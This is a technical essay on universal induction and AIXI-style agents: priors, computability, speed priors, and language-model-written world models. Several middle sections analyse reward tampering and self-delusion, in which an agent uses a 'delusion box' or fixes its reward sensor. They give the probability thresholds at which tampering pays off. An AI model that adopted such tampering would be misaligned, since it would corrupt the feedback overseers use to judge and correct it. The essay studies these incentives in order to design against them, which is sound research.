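The first two treatments agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives the same reward as death. Otherwise, adding a constant to every reward can change the choice under the death reading. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the example makes action 1 worth 0 and action 2 worth 1/3, so an agent that equates silence with death switches to action 2. Under the worst-case reading, the same subtraction lowers both values by 1 and leaves their order unchanged. With negative rewards, death can become the best available outcome, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on agents that seek it for this reason.

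Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-motivated way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. Hibbard's finite stochastic loop programs always produce an observation, so the choice doesn't arise. If such an agent can die, its program has to represent death explicitly, and the designer has to assign death a utility.

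## Defining the agent's goals over the program's internal state

A designer who assigns a utility to death is valuing something that the agent's program represents but the agent never observes. Ordinary goals can also be about things the agent doesn't observe. If the goal is "observe light at every step", holding a torch to the sensor satisfies it as well as keeping the lamp lit. A goal about the lamp itself needs something to refer to, such as a variable in the environment program that records whether the lamp is on.

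Defining goals over the program's internal state gave Hibbard a second reason, besides computability, to keep a single program. Each variable belongs to one program, so with a mixture of programs the designer would have to find the variable that represents the lamp in every program that fits the history.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can control their own observations. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the environment, and the other is a program d for a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent. When the environment produces an observation o_e, the agent receives d(o_e). The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

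Suppose the agent gives probability p to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be its average reward per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that programs the box to report a reward of 1 expects at least p per step. One that leaves the box alone expects at most p r̄ + (1 − p), even if it would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

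p > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 for an agent that earns 0.5 honestly and about 0.91 for one that earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to push p over the threshold, which an agent with a dogmatic prior might never do. Hibbard points out that replacing the mixture with λ(h) doesn't change the argument, because the reward is still part of the observation.

An agent with a goal written in terms of observations has the same incentive. Ring and Orseau halve the value of reaching the goal for each step it takes. If three observations would satisfy the goal but producing them without the box takes ten steps, the agent uses the box if p exceeds 2^-7, or 1/128. An agent that wants to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks observations it can't predict has a reason not to use the box constantly, since the box hides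 the more complex environment behind it. Hibbard wanted a remedy that would also work for agents with other goals.

### Averaging utility over internal states

Let q0 = λ(h), and let z be a history of q0's internal states. Hibbard's designer supplies a utility function u_q0(h, z), which can depend on those states as well as on actions and observations. Since q0 is stochastic, several state histories may fit the same h, so the agent averages over them:

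u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q0) u_q0(h, z).

For example, in the two-state program from Hibbard's three-step history, the running totals after action a and observation 1 were 0.3 for state s0 and 0.5 for s1. If being in s1 is worth 1 and being in s0 is worth 0, the utility at that point is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

This average removes the direct benefit of a false observation. For any planned action, the probability q0 gives a state before the next observation equals the average of its probabilities afterwards, weighted by the probability q0 gives each observation. If q0 represents the box as changing only what the agent sees, using the box can't raise the expected utility of a goal about internal states. It can lower that utility by leaving the agent with less information for later choices.

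The argument requires the same program to forecast the future and evaluate it. In his 2015 book, Hibbard therefore writes utility as u(h_m, h), where h_m is the real history used to select the program and h is an imagined continuation. If the agent selected a new program for each imagined future, it might prefer futures in which misleading observations led it to select a program that gave those futures higher utility. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend a related principle called current-RF optimization. The agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, so it gains nothing from rewriting that function.

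### A guessing game with a delusion box

Hibbard tests his construction on two small environments. In one, a true-or-false variable s keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. The agent normally sees s as its observation o, but it can switch on a box that lets it set o to any value. At each step it also guesses the next value of s, and a correct guess is worth 1.

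During a training period, the agent only learns how the environment works. It finds that if it overrides o for a step or two and then switches the box off, o usually returns to its earlier value. Something other than o must be storing that value, so the learned program needs a separate variable s. After training, the agent switches to its permanent goal, which the designer defined as a match between the agent's previous guess and "the environment variable that is observed".

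Three guesses in four are certain to be right and the fourth has a 50% chance, so the expected utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If the agent keeps the box on, it loses track of s and every guess has a 50% chance of being right. If its goal were about o instead, the agent could set the box to repeat its previous guess and always be right.

| What the guess must match | Box off | Box always on |
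|---|---|---|
| The observation o | 0.875 | 1 |
| The program's variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's figure of 0.875 depends on the agent seeing the current value before it guesses the next one. If the agent has to act before it observes at each step, as in the histories used so far, two of every four guesses have only an even chance of being right, and the figure is 0.75, which is still better than 0.5.

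The agent in this example can still delude itself with the box on three of every four steps without losing anything, because it needs to observe only just after each new draw. In Hibbard's other example, a variable has a 1% chance of flipping unexpectedly at every step, so even one step with the box on slightly reduces the agent's accuracy. He concedes that an agent with an accurate program has no reason to keep observing a deterministic environment, so his argument relies on the real world being stochastic. He also says that he demonstrates his approach by examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

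### Matching a description to a learned program

The designer has to write the goal before the program exists. According to Hibbard, a designer who knows the environment completely, as in chess, can program the model and the goal together. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based goal is impossible. He places the physical world in between, where the designer can describe people or objects, perhaps with text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, and leave the agent to find them in the program it learns. If the goal were "John Smith is healthy", the agent would have to locate both John Smith and his health in that program.

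Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this matching exists but doesn't say how it would work. Even in his examples, a description that works for one program can fail for another. The description "the environment variable that is not observed" picks out one variable in the other example, but it would pick out two in the guessing game, because the program there also needs a pair of hidden variables to count the four steps.

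If no variable in the program matches the description, the agent can keep learning or stop, and the designer will probably notice. A wrong match is harder to detect. A program that predicts a camera's images may have separate variables for the lamp and the image's brightness, and a description based on photographs of lit lamps could match either. An agent that valued the brightness variable would have a reason to use the torch again.

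In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair answer for models that predict badly, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts perfectly and has the goal attached to the wrong variable.

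### Same predictions, different internals

Two programs can agree about every possible observation and still lead the agent to opposite choices. Consider two programs for the guessing game:

- **Overlay:** the box changes only the observation. The variable s continues underneath, and o is the box's value when the box is on and s when it is off.
- **Overwrite:** the box changes s itself. A backup variable keeps the old value up to date and restores it when the box is switched off, and o always equals s.

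No sequence of actions can distinguish them. But if λ(h) is the overwrite program, the agent expects the box to make s match its guess, so keeping the box on is worth 1 instead of 0.5. The designer's description, "the environment variable that is observed", doesn't prevent this, because it fits s even better in the overwrite program, where the agent observes s at every step.

Both programs give every history the same likelihood, so the choice between them depends only on their length. In a language like Hibbard's, the overlay program is probably shorter because it doesn't need a backup variable. In a language that requires every observation to be a copy of a state variable, the overlay program needs an extra variable for the displayed value and loses this advantage. A difference of one bit can therefore change what the agent values without changing its predictions.

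Hibbard's other example offers some evidence that short programs have sensible internal states. He wrote a Java program to test 1,458 simple candidates for the rules behind a repeating sequence of seven observations. Only the true rules reproduced it, apart from a version that swapped the two inputs of one operation. But he searched in the same small language he had used to write the environment. An agent in the physical world has no guarantee that its language matches its environment in this way, and a search through a richer language would probably find many programs that make the same predictions but are organised differently inside.

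### Carrying a goal to a new program

New observations can also change λ(h), and the variable that the goal refers to may not exist in the new program. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal. Hibbard accepts that the match between a description and the model may change as the agent learns, but he gives no rule for the transition.

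A goal about observations avoids the problem, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. Hibbard rejects it for much the same reason.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. His method applies when the old and new models have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations. It searches for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map in the other direction. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

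De Blanc chooses the maps by testing how well each model reproduces the other's predictions. The procedure translates a state from one model into the other, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and measures how far it differs from the first model's own prediction. It makes the same comparison for observations and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total difference.

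He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and then discovers there are five cells. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched the old ends with the new ends, and matched the new middle cell with each of the two old middle cells with a probability of about one half. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as we would hope.

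The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal were instead the third of the four cells, De Blanc's map would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. If the agent later returned to the four-cell model and translated the goal back, the third cell would have a utility of 0.86 and the second 0.13. Since λ(h) can switch repeatedly between two programs, the goal could become more blurred each time. A designer can prevent this by always translating from the original model.

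Translation has an advantage over matching the original description again. If the agent moved from the overlay program to the overwrite program, a good translation would carry the goal from s to the backup variable, which behaves as s did before. Matching again would choose the new s and give the agent a reason to use the box. But translation also preserves a mistaken goal. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models.

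### Two readings of reward

If writing a description is so difficult, the designer could send rewards and let the agent work out what they are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent can't settle this from its observations. Suppose someone sends a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is lit. The agent can read this in two ways:

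- The reward reports the state of the world, so what matters is that the lamp is lit.
- The reward is the number that reaches the sensor, so what matters is that the number is 1.

Suppose a sensor reports 1 when a lamp is lit. One program defines the reward as the lamp being lit, and another defines it as the sensor reading. Both fit the agent's history as long as nobody interferes with the sensor. The agent could experiment by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the sensor while the lamp is dark. This would eliminate a program in which the reading always matches the lamp, but not one in which it matches the lamp unless something blocks the sensor. That program also predicts a 1, but treats it as a false report. The remaining programs differ in which variable counts as the reward, and no observation reveals that. The length prior may even favour the sensor reading, because every program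 has to compute it anyway.

Even a small probability for the sensor reading can lead an agent to tamper. Suppose an honest agent keeps the lamp lit 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 under either reading. Fixing the number at 1 and neglecting the lamp has a higher expected value than honesty only if the sensor reading has a probability above 0.9. But an agent that fixes the number and still looks after the lamp earns 1 under the sensor reading and 0.9 under the other. An agent that averages over both readings therefore prefers this to honesty, however improbable the sensor reading is, unless tampering also lowers what it earns. An agent that plans with λ(h) uses only one reading, so it either ignores the sensor reading or acts on it completely.

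In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. This is a much stronger claim than that the ambiguity exists, because it also depends on what the agent can do to secure its reward and whether anyone can stop it.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible remedies and their concerns about them. Myopia makes the agent care only about the near future, and imitation learning makes it copy human behaviour. Quantilization makes it choose at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the best, and inverse reinforcement learning makes it infer the goal from what people do. Another remedy is risk aversion. In the lamp example, an agent that judges each action by its worst case over both readings won't neglect the lamp, because that could earn 0. But fixing the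 number while looking after the lamp has a worst case of 0.9, the same as honesty, so risk aversion alone doesn't rule out tampering.

Another objection is that a trained system may not pursue reward at all. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this objection as the question of whether reward is the optimisation target. Reward during training might produce useful habits without making the system value reward itself. This could be a good objection for some trained systems, but AIXI maximises reward by definition.

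Hibbard would reply by stating the goal in terms of the model, so that the agent doesn't have to infer it from rewards. Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument by Cohen and colleagues as a reason to study agents with other goals, and extend AIXI to utility functions over whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have nearly equal utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if the agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, it always does better to wait one more step. Their result lets a designer replace the reward with another goal, but it doesn't help find the part of the agent's program that represents the lamp.

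Even a correctly matched goal can create a problem if it refers to people's satisfaction, because the agent could change people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes adding a third argument to the utility function, so that the agent evaluates outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. The agent would then have to find those values in its learned program as well.

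## What can and cannot be computed

An agent's search for λ(h) always finishes when the candidates are Hibbard's finite stochastic loop programs, but on a universal machine it can get stuck on a program that never halts.

### Why the search gets stuck

Suppose an agent considers only deterministic programs on a universal machine and has found a 25-bit program that reproduces its history. To look for a shorter one, it runs every shorter program for a billion steps. All of them print a wrong observation or halt too early, except a 19-bit program that prints the first twelve observations correctly and has printed nothing since. If this program eventually prints the rest, it is λ(h). If it runs forever without printing anything more, λ(h) is the 25-bit program, but the agent can never discover this by waiting.

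The agent cannot calculate, for every n, a time limit within which every n-bit program that ever finishes will have finished. With such a limit, it could determine whether any program finishes by running it for that long, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The longest running time among the n-bit programs that finish therefore grows faster than any computable function of n, as B(n) does in de Blanc's proof.

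No cleverer method can avoid the waiting either. Suppose a program S could return λ(h) for any history. Fix the agent's actions, so that only the observations vary, and write a new program that does the following:

1. It lists all possible observation sequences, shortest first, and runs S on each.
2. It stops at the first sequence whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. There must be one, because there are too few short programs to produce every sequence.
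3. It prints that sequence.

The new program consists of S, the number one million and a few instructions. If S is 10,000 bits long, the whole program is only slightly longer, so it is far shorter than a million bits. But it prints a sequence that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so S can't exist. The same argument rules out a longer S, because we can raise the threshold to a billion by adding about ten bits to the program.

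The agent can still run all the candidate programs in parallel and keep the shortest one found so far that reproduces its history. Only finitely many candidates are shorter than the first one that succeeds, so the agent's choice changes only finitely many times. The final choice is correct, but the agent can't tell when it has reached it.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if an agent gives up on finding the shortest program, it cannot compute predictions that do well in every computable environment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between requiring a predictor to be computable and requiring its forecasts to converge to the truth on every computable sequence.

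Take any computable predictor p, which calculates a probability for the next bit from the bits so far. We can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run p on the empty sequence, and choose as the first bit one to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. If both bits qualify, choose 1.
2. Run p on the sequence so far, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Repeat forever.

For any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that p gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because p is. But p's forecasts never converge to the correct bits, and p incurs at least one bit of log loss per step, while a predictor that runs the sequence's own program has no log loss.

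For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s + 1)/(number of observations + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0, and returns to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. The sequence that defeats the rule is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

A more sophisticated predictor needs a more complicated sequence to defeat it, but the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor p. The program contains p and a few extra instructions, and it runs p at every step.

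No computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. The mixture over all programs does, so it can't be computable. Predictions from λ(h) with loop programs are computable, so they must fail on some computable sequence. One example is a lamp that lights at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A deterministic program with fixed memory eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself, so it can't predict the lamp forever.

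That loss is mild, because a program with a 20-bit counter can follow the lamp for about a million steps, and the agent can then move to a program with a larger counter. A more serious limitation is that a program guaranteed to finish can still take far too long. Hibbard's language allows ten nested loops of a million rounds each, which take 10^60 steps.

### Approximating the mixture

There are several levels between what is computable and what cannot even be approximated. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out which level the Solomonoff mixture belongs to.

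A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a history from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-|q| whenever program q finishes printing the observations. The total never falls and approaches the true value, but nobody can calculate how close it is at any given time.

The agent forecasts the next observation by dividing one such total by another, and the ratio can rise or fall as more programs produce output. Suppose programs with a total weight of 0.02 have so far printed the history, and half of that weight belongs to programs that then print light. The forecast of light is 0.5. If more programs, with a weight of 0.02, print the history and then dark, the forecast falls to 0.25. If others, with a weight of 0.04, then print the history followed by light, it rises to 0.625.

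Leike and Hutter proved that no other method can approximate these forecasts from below. Sterkenburg has a shorter proof, which builds another troublesome sequence. Suppose a program could produce rising lower bounds for the probability that the next bit is 1:

1. Consider sequences consisting only of 1s, and calculate better and better lower bounds for the forecast of another 1 after each of them. Since an endless run of 1s is computable, the mixture learns to predict it, and for some length the bound must pass 1/2.
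2. Write down that many 1s, followed by a 0.
3. Do the same again from there. The sequence so far followed by endless 1s is also computable, so another bound must pass 1/2. Write down those 1s and another 0, and continue forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, but infinitely often the mixture gives a 1 probability above 1/2 when the next bit is 0. The mixture therefore fails to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. The proof needs rising bounds because a bound that has passed 1/2 stays above it. If the estimate could fall again, we would not know when to write the 0.

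The forecasts are only limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but an estimate may be worse than the one before it. The same is true of Solomonoff's rescaled version, in which the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. Removing the programs that eventually stop printing makes the forecasts harder to compute, because no finite wait can confirm that a program will keep printing forever. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines, the resulting mixture isn't even limit computable.

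An agent that has to act can't wait for the estimates to converge. Sterkenburg points out that if the agent uses a computable rule to decide when to stop refining them, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

### The level at which AIXI sits

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI, which must choose actions as well as predict, is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from following that policy would tend to 0. But this environment always fits the history and so keeps at least its prior weight w, which means the value AIXI expects from deviating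 would be at least w. AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter use halting oracles to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will finish. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that can use the first, and so on. Anything computable with a first-level oracle is limit computable, and an ordinary computer can't approximate anything above that level. Leike and Hutter therefore argue that a useful ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable.

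| Agent | Oracle level sufficient for the best action | Oracle level sufficient to come within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never falls silent | 1 | None |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive definition | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | 3 | 2 |

Finding a nearly optimal action is one level easier than finding an optimal one because actions can tie. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, an agent can keep improving its estimates of their values without ever learning that they are equal. An agent that only needs to be within ε of the best value can stop once its estimates are close enough.

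The original definition for an infinite horizon needs a further level because it counts only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while action b gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, a has value 0, so the agent takes b. The recursive definition adds each reward as it arrives, so the agent takes a and the approximation becomes limit-computable.

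These are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable on any machine, but they prove their other matching or partial lower bounds only for specially built machines. On one such machine, the original infinite-horizon version of AIXI isn't limit computable, even to within a fixed ε.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own remedy was AIXItl, which searches over policies, written as programs that choose the agent's actions. It limits these programs to l bits and to t steps of computation for each action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward the program will earn, and AIXItl takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

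AIXItl considers only programs with a formal proof that they never overestimate their expected reward, because otherwise it could choose a bad program whose estimate was enormous. Hutter therefore needs a system of logic that can describe a universal machine and in which he can search for proofs. He claims that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any other agent within the same limits, by a measure of intelligence that he defines for the purpose.

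AIXItl needs on the order of t × 2^l steps to choose each action, which is about 10^33 steps when l = 100 and t = 1,000. Because it requires proofs, it also can't use an excellent program whose estimates nobody can prove sound. Its guarantee doesn't cover agents longer than l bits.

### Levin search

A fixed time limit wastes effort on hopeless programs and may still be too short for a good one. Levin search avoids choosing a limit in advance by giving shorter programs more time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version that runs in phases. In phase i, each program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps. A program that needs t steps to print the data therefore succeeds in the first phase i for which

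|p| + log2 t ≤ i.

Suppose two programs reproduce the same history. The first is 20 bits long and takes 2^30 steps, about a billion, and the second is 35 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, about a thousand. The length prior makes the first program 2^15, or 32,768, times as probable as the second. If we replace length with length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, the totals are 20 + 30 = 50 for the first program and 35 + 10 = 45 for the second, which makes the second 2^5, or 32, times as probable as the first.

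The search also finds the longer program sooner. No program can block the search, because every phase ends. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps in total. At a billion steps a second, the first 45 phases take about 36 days and the first 50 take about three and a half years.

An agent that prefers faster programs is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest program that fits its history. The faster program and the shortest one may predict different futures. By preferring the faster one, the agent assumes that its environment takes little computation to simulate, and its observations so far don't favor that assumption over the alternative.

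### Speed priors

A speed prior builds this assumption into the probabilities. Filan and colleagues give program p the weight 2^-|p|/t, where t is the number of steps p takes to print the data. The strings that no program can print within t steps then have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior (2002) penalises length more. For each phase i in which a program succeeds, it adds 2^-i times the program's usual weight, 2^-|p|. Length counts twice because shorter programs also succeed in earlier phases. Filan and colleagues show that the total is 2^(-2|p|)/t up to a constant factor. In the example the penalties become 70 and 80, so the 20-bit program still has the larger weight.

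| | Filan and colleagues' prior | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a program | \|p\| + log2 t | 2\|p\| + log2 t |
| 20 bits, 2^30 steps | 50 | 70 |
| 35 bits, 2^10 steps | 45 | 80 |
| Errors on a deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time | Grow at most as log n | Grow at most as log n |
| Extra loss on noisy data | At most of order √(n log n) | No useful bound known |
| Time to approximate, in general | Doubly exponential | Exponential |
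| Time to approximate on a sequence computable in polynomial time | Exponential | Polynomial |

Here n is the number of observations, and "polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The logarithm in the error bounds comes from discounting slow programs. If the true program needs n² steps to print n observations, its running time adds about 40 bits to its penalty after a million observations. Solomonoff's mixture would penalize the program only for its length.

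For noisy data, Filan and colleagues compare their predictor with one that knows the true probabilities. If that predictor's expected total loss is L, with at most 1 lost per step, theirs loses at most

2D + 2√(L × D)

more, where D grows no faster than log n. For illustration, suppose D is 50 after a million observations and the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors. The speed prior then makes at most about 4,600 more.

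The proof doesn't carry over to Schmidhuber's prior. In this setting the machine reads random bits as part of its program, so a prior that counts length twice also counts the noise twice. For fair coin flips, the bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to n, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that no bound like theirs holds for Schmidhuber's prior on noisy data.

The doubled penalty makes Schmidhuber's prior easier to calculate. After k phases, the programs that haven't yet succeeded can contribute at most 2^-k to his prior, but up to 2/(k + 1) to the other. Getting this bound below one in a million takes 20 phases for Schmidhuber's prior and about two million for the other, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before.

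Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. The proof uses Putnam's argument with a time limit. If a polynomial-time program could closely approximate the prior, another could use it to generate a sequence on which every prediction is wrong. But the theorem allows only about log n errors on such a sequence.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time. The designer has to choose in advance how fast the running times of the hypotheses may grow, so the predictor can miss patterns that take longer to compute.

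### A context-tree agent and networks trained on programs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, describes MC-AIXI-CTW, the first well-known working approximation of AIXI. It uses a context tree instead of general programs to predict each bit of an observation from the most recent bits of the history. The tree branches on the value of the last bit, then the one before it, and so on. Each leaf holds an estimate of the next bit's probability.

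Trees with shorter descriptions get more prior weight, as shorter programs do under the length prior. Context tree weighting calculates the exact average over all 458,330 possible trees of depth five or less by updating only the six nodes on one path. The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of working through every branch. Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze.

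A context tree can't use history from further back than its depth. It would have to reach back about a thousand presses to predict the lamp that lights on every thousandth press.

Grau-Moya and colleagues' *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) returned to general programs but avoided searching through them. They ran random programs on a universal machine with a limit on computation, and trained neural networks to predict the output. Predicting with the mixture over the sampled programs gives the lowest possible average log loss on this data. A network that reached that loss would forecast as the mixture does, without running any programs when it predicts. Their results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from this data, and that larger networks do it better.

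Other researchers have looked for a preference for simplicity in networks not trained on programs. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who gave a network random parameters and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up far more often. The probability of a function was roughly 2^-K̃, where K̃ is an estimate of its complexity from a standard compression algorithm, used because K isn't computable.

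Sterkenburg doubts that it helps to call such systems approximations of Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, someone can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within the chosen time limit, so every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. Each approximation also loses the guarantee of success on all computable sequences. On this view, the important facts about a network trained on random programs are which programs the researchers sampled and how long they ran them, because those choices determine what the network learns to predict.

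### A geometric bound on code length

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect the mixture to a different measure of simplicity. They consider a statistical model with adjustable parameters w, such as the weights of a neural network, and a prior distribution over them. The model's evidence Z_n is the probability it gives to n observations, averaged over the prior.

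The evidence falls as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on how much of the parameter space fits well. Some parameters give forecasts within a small relative entropy ε of the best. As ε shrinks, their share of the prior shrinks roughly as ε^κ, where κ is the learning coefficient. When κ is small, many parameter settings work almost equally well, so the model doesn't need precise values.

For a regular model, in which different parameter values give different forecasts and the data can determine each one, κ is half the number of parameters. This agrees with Grünwald's estimate of half of log2 n bits for each probability in a program. Neural networks are usually singular models, in which many parameter values produce the same forecasts and κ can be smaller.

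Suppose a model sets the probability of light to 1/2 + ab/4, with a and b spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the lamp behaves like a fair coin, any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. The model's learning coefficient is then 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has a coefficient of 1.

Troiani and Murfet prove that if M is the Solomonoff mixture and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, then

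−log M(data) ≤ n L_n + κ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that doesn't grow with n.

The logarithms are natural, and L_n is the average log loss of the best parameters on the data. The whole number m measures how the best settings overlap, and it is 2 in the lamp model. After a million observations, the two middle terms come to about 6 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a regular two-parameter model.

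The proof needs one fixed program that works for every n, since a new program for each n could itself grow longer. Troiani and Murfet's program doesn't see the data or know n. It generates a sequence as follows:

1. It starts with a box that contains all the parameters.
2. Before output number t, it divides the box into smaller ones and picks one at random according to the prior. It repeats this until moving the parameters within the box can't change the log probability of any output by more than 1/t².
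3. It draws the next output from the model, with the parameters set to the centre of the current box.

The errors from using the centre add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, or about 1.64. The program therefore gives any sequence a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's evidence. By dominance, the mixture gives the sequence at least a fixed fraction of that probability. The terms with κ and m then come from Sumio Watanabe's earlier theorem on how the evidence behaves for large n.

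This is only an upper bound, and another program may do much better. In the lamp example, the mixture also contains a short program for a fair coin. Applying dominance to that program gives a bound of n bits plus a constant, with no log n term. The bound with the log n term is more useful when the best parameters have no short description, as with a coin whose bias is an arbitrary decimal.

The theorem also has little bearing on trained networks. The evidence averages over every parameter setting, while gradient descent follows one path to one setting. The proof doesn't show that this path leads to a region with a small learning coefficient or to a network that a short program could replace. The theorem requires every possible output to have a probability above some fixed minimum, and the constant includes the bits needed to describe the model and its prior. It also assumes independent draws,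 which an agent's history doesn't provide because each observation can depend on everything the agent has done.

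## Environment programs written by language models

An agent can skip most of the search for λ(h) if a large language model supplies good candidates. These models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, including code, and they can often write a plausible environment program after reading a record of what the agent has seen.

### Writing, replaying and revising

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that learns this way. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do and how to complete each level. The agent is OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running one of OpenAI's language models, and it maintains a Python program that describes the game:

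1. The language model writes or edits the program. One part updates the state of the game after an action, another reconstructs the starting state and draws the grid, and a third plans.
2. A verifier replays the recorded attempts inside the program and compares the predicted grids with the real ones.
3. If they differ, the language model revises the program.
4. From time to time, the agent receives a prompt to simplify the program by replacing special cases with shared rules.
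5. The planner looks for actions that complete the level in the program. A plan executor takes them in the real game one at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

The official score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. On the 25 public games, this agent averaged 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and 41.29% with GPT-5.4.

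### The loop in terms of Bayes' theorem

Replay acts as the all-or-nothing likelihood of a deterministic program. This suits ARC-AGI-3 because its games are deterministic.

Bayes' theorem rules out a program with a likelihood of 0, but the agent edits the program and tests the new version. Editing is much faster than writing a new program from scratch, though it keeps the search close to programs the agent has already written.

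Replay can't distinguish between programs that all fit the agent's history, so the recording in the lamp example would always pass. Rodionov's prompts therefore forbid the agent from loading recorded observations into its program. A length prior would eventually make this ban unnecessary.

The simplification prompts are a rough substitute for the length prior. They tell the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't require and to assume that the real rules are simpler than its current explanation. The agent uses its own judgment of what is simpler instead of counting bits. It also mostly compares a program with edited versions of it, so it can miss a shorter program based on a different idea.

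A language model is more likely to write some programs than others, and these probabilities act as a second, unstated prior. Suppose it writes program A with probability 1/8 and program B with probability 1/1,024, and both fit the history. An agent that keeps the first program to pass replay will choose A 128 times as often as B, as if A were seven bits shorter. Using a language model is therefore like measuring length in a programming language where the programs the model tends to write are short.

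Program lengths in that language change with the model and the wording of the prompt, and nobody can look them up. The language model gives some programs such low probability that the agent will never see them. The convergence theorems for λ(h) and the mixture assume that the true program is among the candidates, so they don't apply to an agent whose language model never writes that program.

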